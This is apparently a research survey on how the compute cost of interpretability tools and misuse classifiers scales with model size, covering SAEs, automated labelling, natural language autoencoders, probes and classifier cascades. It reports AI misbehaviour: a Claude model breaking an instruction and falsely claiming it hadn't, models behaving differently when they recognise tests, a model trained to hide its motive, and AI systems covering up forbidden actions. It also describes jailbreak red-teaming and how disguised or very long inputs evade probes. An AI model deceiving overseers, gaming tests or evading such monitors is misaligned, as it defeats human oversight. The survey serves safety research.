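All four exponents are below 1, so the number of neurons to examine grows more slowly than the model. This favors automated analysis, since the AI doing the analysis can grow too. But following a large model's reasoning by hand remains impractical, because 286,000 neurons per token is far more than a person can check.

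inneratom-ai also disputes Goodfire's sparsity figure. The 92.2% excludes one expert that processes every token, which Goodfire left untouched. Counting that expert, Goodfire's method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the figure down to 12%. The group plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure next.

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model need a dictionary. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra concepts into the residual stream but not into neurons, partly because packing them everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, both sides could be correct about the part they study, and researchers who want to read the residual stream may still need SAEs. It is also unclear how well the results apply to the most capable models. testingthewaters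 (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of Goodfire's work to carry over, but notes that outsiders can't check this for models whose designs labs haven't published.

Neurons already have some practical use in safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models to detect harmful text, without extra training. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. Part of the method was to compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which requires a trustworthy earlier version.

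The compute needed to interpret larger models therefore looks more likely to stay manageable with neurons than with SAEs. Neurons need no extra training, and the number that matter on each token has grown more slowly than the model in every family measured, although those measurements stop at 27 billion parameters. A full set of SAEs would take a constant share of training compute only if the number of latents could grow no faster than the model's width, and nobody has shown that SAEs of that size would be complete enough to reveal an unknown fault.

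## Labelling and analysing what is inside larger models

Neurons and latents are unlabelled, so someone has to find out what each one represents and how they combine to produce an answer. At five minutes each, labelling ten million latents would take one person about 833,000 hours, or more than 400 working years.

### Tracing one answer by hand

Working out how latents combine is slower still. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a dictionary of 30 million latents in place of the model's neurons. For each prompt, software graphed how the latents influenced one another as the model produced its answer, and removed those that had little effect. The researchers then read example texts for the remaining latents, and labelled the latents and grouped related ones by hand.

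One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and these combined with latents for capitals to produce "Austin". A graph like this is only a hypothesis because the dictionary is an imperfect copy of the model. The researchers therefore tested this one on the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

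Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours per attempt and one success in four, a satisfying account of the model's response to one short prompt would take 12 hours on average. Checking a coding agent this way would be impractical, because a single task may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

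### Labels written by a model

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The non-profit lab Transluce later trained small open models for the job and used them to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper open-source version for SAE latents at the research group EleutherAI. It works like this:

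1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of varied text and record where each latent activates.
2. For each latent, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it activates, and mark the tokens responsible.
3. Give the passages to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
4. Give a language model only that description and 100 other passages, and have it predict which ones activate the latent. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the label's score.

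OpenAI originally scored labels by simulation, in which a model uses the label to predict how strongly a neuron activates on every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced this with simpler questions. In "detection", the model decides whether a passage activates the latent, and in "fuzzing" it decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. People also rated 81 of the labels. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the simpler tests, which take less compute, matched human ratings about as well as simulation did.

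Paulo and colleagues put the price of labelling at $200 per million latents, or $2,000 for ten million. The table compares this with other prices, all scaled to ten million latents.

| Task | Source of the price | Cost for ten million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from Llama 3.1 70B | Paulo and colleagues | $2,000 |
| Detection scores from Llama 70B | Paulo and colleagues | $59,000 |
| Fuzzing scores from Llama 70B | Paulo and colleagues | $68,000 |
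| Simulation scores from Llama 70B, one token at a time | Paulo and colleagues | $1.9 million |

The $2,000 figure looks low, because at the price per token implied by the detection and fuzzing costs, the example passages alone would cost about $4,400. EleutherAI's published estimate for GPT-2 works out to about $8,700 for ten million latents with Llama 3.1 and $57,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with $1.3 million for earlier methods. Actual costs can be higher still. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $5 to label 540 latents and $45 to score the labels. At that rate, labelling and scoring ten million latents would cost more than $900,000.

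By all of these figures, checking a label costs more than writing it, often many times more, because the checker has to read many more passages. Labelling the 1.28 billion latents in a full set of dictionaries for a 70-billion-parameter model would cost $256,000, and checking the labels with detection scores would cost another $7.5 million. The same model's 2.6 million neurons would cost about $500 to label and $15,000 to check.

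The compute needed to label a model's latents should grow more slowly than the compute needed to train the model, as long as the labelling model can stay the same size. Suppose the next model has eight times as many parameters and latents and takes 64 times as much compute to train. Labelling then takes eight times as much compute, so labelling compute grows as training compute to the power of 0.5. If the labelling model also has to be eight times larger, labelling takes 64 times as much compute and the exponent is 1.

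So far a modest labeller has been enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels didn't score much higher than Llama's, and both were about as good as a person's. But the latents came from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and 32-token passages can't reveal a concept that depends on several pages of text. Paulo and colleagues expect such latents to need a stronger and more expensive labeller. They also point out that describing what triggers a latent means roughly reproducing the model's computation up to that point, which gets harder as models get more capable.

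Describing how a latent affects the output may stay easier than describing what activates it. The passages that activated one latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B had no simple pattern, but when the researchers turned it on, the model wrote words related to reputation.

The labeller also needs enough passages in which each latent activates. In a Gemma dictionary of 131,000 latents, 30% activated at most 200 times in the 10 million tokens, compared with about 10% in a dictionary of 16,000. Using text closer to the model's training data helped, but a developer looking for a rare and dangerous concept may have to collect much more text before there is anything to label.

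### How far to trust a single label

A developer who wants to monitor a latent labelled "deception" needs that particular label to be right. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how stable label scores are by repeatedly scoring latents from two models while changing the collection of text, the random sample of passages, the labelling model or the wording of the label.

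Average scores barely changed. On the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Scores for individual latents were much less stable. For three of the four scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring latents in one random sample overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Rewording a label noticeably changed the scores from fuzzing, the method that had agreed best with people in the earlier study.

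Some of this noise probably comes from the small amount of text. Van der Ben and colleagues used 320,000 tokens per collection, about a thirtieth as many as Paulo and colleagues. The labels stayed similar in meaning when their scores changed, so many may be fine, but a developer can't tell which ones without a stable score.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the dictionary altogether. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but the compressed form is ordinary text. The Anthropic team builds it from two copies of the guarded model:

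1. The verbalizer receives the activations h from one token at one layer, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only z and produces ĥ, its estimate of h.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h. At the same time, ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to make better estimates from the same descriptions.

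As with an SAE, the loss is the squared difference between h and ĥ. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 1.0 and the NLA gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require z to make sense to a person. An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. The team therefore starts by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each token, which already gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their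 bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

### What the descriptions revealed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

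NLAs also help detect when models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 NLA descriptions referred to an evaluation. The rate was 16% in tests for destructive actions while coding and 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, but less than 1% in real conversations. Making tests more realistic tended to lower the rate. These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

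The hardest trial was an auditing game, which an AI auditor won if it found the motive behind a model's odd behaviour. The researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this motive. Auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools, including SAEs. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. When auditors could search the documents that had taught the model about reward models, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

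The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's individual habits but not reward models. A developer who doesn't know which layer to read would have to train and run several NLAs.

### Errors that more training has not fixed

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. In a test with a short poem about a carrot, the description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The team therefore reads the descriptions for themes and confirms findings by other methods. As training continued, the FVE rose and the descriptions became more informative, but the rate of false statements stayed about the same. Using more compute for the same kind of training may therefore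 not reduce that rate.

Rereading the prompt is enough to catch an NLA's errors about it, but nobody can check a statement about the model's motives so directly. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, objects that a reader can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbalizer may fabricate the thoughts a monitor is looking for. This objection is fair when NLAs are the only evidence, but it matters less when researchers can confirm what an NLA suggests, as with the mistranslated training data.

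NLAs may also miss things that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor. A July 2026 Anthropic paper found that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations, "atop a much larger volume of automatic processing", according to the summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. If verbalizers have the same limit, a description that shows no problem is weak evidence that none exists.

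### The cost of reading a model with its own copy

Training an NLA takes little compute compared with training the model it analyses, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call NLAs expensive to train. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. At their full rated speed, those chips could perform at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs in that time. Training a model of that size on 14 trillion tokens, as Google did, takes about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, over a thousand times as much. The NLA figure covers one layer and leaves out the initial training on summaries.

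Running the verbalizer takes much more compute. It is as large as the guarded model and writes about 500 tokens per activation, so each reading takes roughly 500 times as much compute as the guarded model used on that token. Reading every token at one layer would add 50,000% overhead. To keep the overhead at 5%, a developer could read only one token in 10,000.

For a fixed number of readings per conversation, the cost exponent is 1, because the verbalizer grows with the model it reads and the relative overhead stays constant. Cheaper AI reduces the relative cost of classifiers, which a developer can build from a small or older model, but not that of a verbalizer made from a copy of the newest model, which always costs as much per token as that model. The exponent would be above 1 if more capable models needed longer descriptions or readings from more layers.

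Random readings are also more likely to miss relevant tokens in longer conversations. Suppose a model's intention to deceive shows up in the activations of 20 tokens. Fifty random readings have an 18% chance of hitting at least one of them in a 5,000-token conversation, but only a 0.2% chance in an agent's 500,000-token transcript. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 readings usually missed the few relevant tokens.

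A smaller verbalizer would lower the exponent if its size could grow more slowly than the guarded model's. But it would have to learn to read the activations of a model unlike itself, and it might not have learned enough to describe what they represent. No published test seems to have compared verbalizers of several sizes on the same model. The study's NLAs, for two Haiku models and Opus 4.6, were each the size of their target and had different training budgets, so comparing them can't show whether a smaller verbalizer would work.

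Shorter output is another way to save compute. The researchers also trained verbalizers to answer specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model detects that it is being evaluated. These answers can take a few tokens instead of 500. But scores moved by up to 10% when the researchers reworded a question, and the answers included confidently stated false details that were harder to spot than those in free descriptions. The developer also has to know what to ask, and would be unlikely to think of asking whether Opus 4.6 had mistaken an English speaker for a Russian.

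### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing a complete account of how models work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress towards that goal had disappointed them. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, that of large models acting as agents over long chains of reasoning. The team also gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. Their reconstruction error showed no sign of going away, and the team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

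The team still works with model internals, but now judges methods by whether they solve a specific safety problem, and tries the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the model recognised them as tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this subtraction, despite years of investment. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

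A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by predicting its uses. Nanda and colleagues call the ambitious goal one bet among several and don't claim that others should abandon it, but they want their own work to be useful within about ten years.

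Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, with a shorter deadline. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into understandable parts and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise. Much of its other work involves monitoring models for misaligned thoughts that they don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

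Part of the reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for ordinary monitors to read. Claude and other AI systems had also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. But these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

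### Amodei's race

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. He thought that researchers could probably learn to diagnose most problems from a model's internals within five to ten years, but that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He called the lack of understanding of how models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", in a passage quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, according to Longterm Wiki.

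When Amodei wrote, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Interpretability also advanced, from graphs that took researchers hours to read to descriptions that an AI auditor can search by itself, and it has helped to explain faults in models that Anthropic was about to release. But the auditor finds a planted motive in only about one attempt in seven, which is far from reliably detecting most problems. Both teams have given up full understanding as their main goal. Labelling is now cheap enough to keep up with larger models, but the reliability of individual labels and descriptions has fallen behind, and so far neither larger labellers nor longer NLA training has improved it much.

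## How large misuse classifiers must be

Misuse classifiers have a narrower task than interpretability tools because they only need to estimate whether an exchange is harmful, not describe everything a model represents. A small classifier may therefore be able to screen a much larger model.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's classifiers start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted topics matter because without them the classifier refuses too many harmless questions. The team turns the list into a classifier in four steps:

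1. A model without safety training writes questions on every topic in the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software makes varied copies by translating, paraphrasing and reformatting the examples, and an AI red-teamer adds new attacks.
4. The team trains language models on these labelled examples, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

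The input classifier reads the user's whole message before giving a verdict. The output classifier has to judge an answer that the guarded model is still writing, so after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If y is the correct label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and p_t is the estimate after token t, training minimises:

loss = λ × L_text + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

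L_text, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly, and it keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. For a harmless answer, an estimate of 0.5 adds 0.69 and one of 0.99 adds 4.6.

Because the system can't undo a decision to cut off an answer, the team got better results by training on the highest estimate so far instead of each token's own estimate.

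Anthropic changes the policy by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining the classifier. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) explains that Meta's Llama Guard models take the list of forbidden categories as part of their prompt. A developer can therefore swap in another list without retraining.

### Recognising what a larger model writes

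Many people could tell that a text explains how to make a poison gas, but few could write correct instructions. If the instructions have ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets all ten right only 11% of the time. A weak classifier that flags each step as dangerous 30% of the time would still flag at least one step 97% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the classifier's chances to detect misuse are independent, but often they aren't. The classifier misses all ten steps if the text is in a language or code it can't interpret. It also misses all ten if the material is technical and the dangerous version differs from ordinary chemistry only in details the classifier never learned.

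Text that is hard for a classifier to follow is often hard for the model it guards too. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science exam with the questions disguised in two ways, and its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. This offers some protection when the classifier is small, because an attacker who hides a question from it also gets a worse answer. But the drop depended heavily on the disguise, and it might be smaller for a more capable model.

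Dual-use material is also difficult to classify because the same activity can be harmless or harmful depending on its purpose. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) treats writing a security patch as always harmless and stealing passwords as always harmful. Scanning a network is harmful only if it is done for a harmful purpose. A classifier needs context to tell a paid security test from preparation for a break-in, and more technical knowledge may not help.

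Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) tested whether larger models handle such cases better. They gave three sizes of Google's Gemini 2.5 the same instructions for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Model, smallest first | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite | 25.5% | 11.4% |
| Flash | 14.1% | 8.6% |
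| Pro | 6.7% | 16.0% |

The largest model was best at clearing harmless questions but missed the most attacks. Part of the difference may come from how readily each model flags a question, because these classifiers gave only a verdict and had no threshold to adjust.

### Guard models in several sizes

Companies and researchers also publish ready-made classifiers, called guard models, most of which have 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their publishers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.85.

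Larger misuse classifiers do only slightly better than small ones on common benchmarks. *UniGuard* (2026) gave the same further training to three sizes of Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of guard models. The 4-billion-parameter version did marginally better than the 0.6-billion one, and the 8-billion version didn't consistently beat the 4-billion one. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters had the best average F1 at classifying prompts, but its 0.6-billion version came second, ahead of the 4-billion Qwen3Guard.

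*GLiGuard* (2026) describes an even smaller model, with 0.3 billion parameters. It scores all the categories in a single pass instead of writing out a verdict word by word. It came within 1.7 points of the best average F1 on prompts and beat Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. The models that did better overall were 23 to 90 times larger.

What a developer counts as harmful can affect a classifier's score more than the classifier's size does. On two multilingual benchmarks, the smallest Qwen3Guard had an average F1 of 61.0 on prompts under its loose setting. Its strict setting, which also flags borderline content, raised that to 79.3, close to the 80.6 of a rival with 4 billion parameters.

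Size helped more consistently in *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guard models on the prompts, written reasoning and final answers of reasoning models. Within each family, guards built on larger models detected more unsafe content. But YuFeng-XGuard's 8-billion-parameter model beat a Qwen3Guard of the same size built on the same base model, possibly because it was trained on more data.

These benchmarks are a poor guide to the classifier size a frontier developer needs. An F1 score on a test with many harmful examples is weak evidence of how a classifier performs at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The test texts also stay the same when a new model comes out, so they can't show whether that model's answers are harder to judge.

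### Red-teaming the first classifiers

The two best-known results for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, come from different systems. One is from human red-teaming of the early prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody had got more than six with similar detail.

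The later pair of classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, had only automated tests. The chatbot refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with this pair, compared with 14% without it. The study therefore shows that classifiers can be robust or practical to run, but the pair that was practical to run did not go through the human test used on the earlier pair.

### Reusing the guarded model's computation

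A separate classifier has to process a conversation the guarded model has already processed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of avoiding this duplication.

One was to use linear probes. A probe scores every token, so the difficulty is combining thousands of scores into one verdict. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row are harmful and score 3, while the rest score −3. The average is −2.94, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability of only 0.05. A moving average avoids this dilution by giving half its weight to the newest token:

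EMA_t = 0.5 × score_t + 0.5 × EMA_(t−1)

By the end of the harmful passage, the moving average reaches 2.99, or a probability of 0.95. The probe uses the highest value the average reaches anywhere in the prompt.

The other approach was a shared backbone, in which the developer copies the guarded model's last layer and retrains the copy to answer "harmful" or "not". The earlier layers run once and feed both the original layer, which continues the conversation, and the copy, which classifies it. In a model with 80 equal layers, the extra layer adds about 1.25% to the compute. The model also processes a short question about whether the text is harmful, which the team estimated would add 3%.

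The team compared these methods with separate classifiers of four sizes, which needed 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the guarded model's compute. Its test used requests for information about biological weapons.

| Method | Share of the guarded model's compute | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on average activations | About 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | About 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
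| One retrained layer | About 4% | Similar to the 25% classifier |

The costs in this table are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. No red-teamers attacked these monitors directly, and the smaller classifiers might have improved with longer training.

These methods work because the guarded model has to interpret a request in order to answer it. If it can understand an obscure language or a technical argument, its activations represent some of the meaning, and the probe only has to find the relevant pattern. Results from the retrained layer give some evidence of this. It did worse than fully trained classifiers on examples similar to its training data, but matched the 25% classifier on unfamiliar ones. The team attributes its performance on unfamiliar examples to the larger model underneath.

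A probe's share of compute also shrinks as the guarded model grows. With L layers of width d, a probe that reads every layer takes about 2Ld FLOPs per token, while running the model takes about 24Ld². The probe's share is therefore about 1/(12d), or 0.001% at a width of 8,192. If the next model has twice the layers and twice the width, its compute rises eightfold and the probe's rises fourfold. Provided the probe's failure rate stays the same, the compute needed for probing therefore grows as the model's compute to the power of 0.67.

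Developers have to train a new probe for every model. *PGuard* (2026) applied the same plug-in guard method to Qwen models with 8 to 122 billion parameters, choosing the layers and training a new guard for each one. The guard's weights took up at most 0.41 GiB of memory per chip. Larger guarded models improved the guard's results more on some tasks than on others, so better activations don't automatically make a better guard.

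It is also unclear how much a probe gains from reading the original run. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) tested monitors trained to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the original activations, and others used activations from a replay with a changed wording, format or system prompt. The original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best replay. For those tasks, the main advantage of reading the original run was that its activations had already been computed. Misuse detection may be different, but it probably depends even more on what the text means.

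### Probes in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues improved the probe's training for the system they described in January 2026. A harmful exchange usually starts with harmless text, but its label covers the whole exchange. If training pushed every token towards a high score, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. The team therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, giving z̄_t, and weighted the loss towards the passages with the highest averages:

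loss = Σ_t w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function and τ controls how heavily the loss weights high-scoring passages. With τ = 1, a passage that scores 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore barely affects the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any passage that would set off a false alarm.

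On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat another about a third the size of the Haiku one. However, it flagged more harmless science questions. The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

When the probe in the final system passes an exchange on to the Haiku classifier, the system combines their scores, giving the probe's a weight of 55% and the classifier's 45%. The table compares this system with its predecessors.

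| System | Overhead | Measured against | Refusals on real traffic | Human red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Not reported | – | About 44% | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Haiku pair, 2025 | 23.7% | Guarded model's running cost | 0.38 points more | None |
| Moving-average probe, 2025 | About 0.1% | Guarded model's compute | Not measured | None |
| One retrained layer, 2025 | About 4% | Guarded model's compute | Not measured | None |
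| Older pair, retested for the 2026 study | 100% | Itself | 0.073% | 13 serious flaws in 695,000 queries |
| Single classifier for question and answer, 2026 | 150% | Older pair | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger one, 2026 | 27.8% | Older pair | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier, 2026 | 3.5% | Older pair | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system's 3.5% is a share of the older pair's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. If the older pair cost 23.7% as much to run as the model it guarded, as the Haiku pair did, the new system would cost about 0.8% as much. This conversion is rough because the systems guarded different models.

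The new design cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073% for the older pair in the 2026 study to 0.05%. Anthropic reports a larger fall because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. The two designs before the new one refused slightly less than it did.

The red-teaming result is encouraging but uncertain. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The final system might therefore be no more robust than the older pair. But it takes much less compute to run, and red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a way to get detailed answers to all eight questions.

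### The cost of a two-stage cascade

Most of the saving comes from running the expensive classifier on only a small share of traffic. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and the first passes on a share p of exchanges, then:

expected overhead = c₁ + p × c₂

With c₁ = 0.5%, c₂ = 25% and p = 5%, the expected overhead is 0.5% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.75%. It rises steadily as the first stage passes on more:

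| Share passed on | Expected overhead |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75% |
| 5% | 1.75% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 25.5% |

The formula closely reproduces the eightfold reduction in compute that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's classifiers. In the cascade without a probe, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

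A cascade also makes a very large second stage practical. If the second classifier takes as much compute to run as the guarded model, c₂ is 100%, but the expected overhead is only 5.5% when the first stage sends it 5% of traffic. A developer who worries that small classifiers can't follow a frontier model could use that model itself as the second stage.

The main risk to this estimate is that p rises. A chemical-weapons probe can leave nearly all conversations unflagged, but a probe that covers most of biology or cybersecurity will flag many more. Raising p from 5% to 20% triples the overhead in the table. Developers can keep p down by raising the first stage's threshold, but then it misses more attacks, which the second stage never checks. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 93% of all attacks.

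### Inputs of a million tokens

The first stage has to work on every kind of input, including very long prompts. Google's team found this hard when it built probes to detect requests for cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team had trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The long prompts in its tests contained large amounts of ordinary code, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

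| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest single scores (20 heads) | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

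An attention probe averages scores across tokens, giving more weight to those it has learned to treat as relevant. Over a million tokens, this average can still dilute a short harmful passage. Using the highest token score instead avoids dilution but creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of at least one false alarm.

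The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Averaging makes a single odd token less likely to trigger the probe, and using the highest average keeps a harmful passage from being diluted by a million harmless tokens. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the computing resources, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory.

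Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, to search for probe designs. One of its designs performed about as well as the team's best. This is a small example of AI progress directly improving a safety tool.

Adding a larger model as a second stage helped further. A cascade from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth the cost, although the uncertainty was large. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini products.

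The probes were less reliable against unfamiliar attacks. The rolling attention probe missed 42% of the disguised requests that an AI had written for the test, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Cybersecurity on a newer model

A long session with a coding agent can mix harmless and harmful work, so it helps to know which part is harmful. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a probe for this on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters. It compresses the activations from one layer to 64 numbers and updates a small memory after every token, so each score also reflects earlier tokens.

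Much of the probe's performance comes from its training data. A language model divided more than 52,000 conversations into about a million passages and labelled each one after working through a series of policy questions. This would be too expensive to do for every live conversation, but the developer only has to do it once, for training. Detection was still improving at a million passages, so more data may help even if the probe stays the same size.

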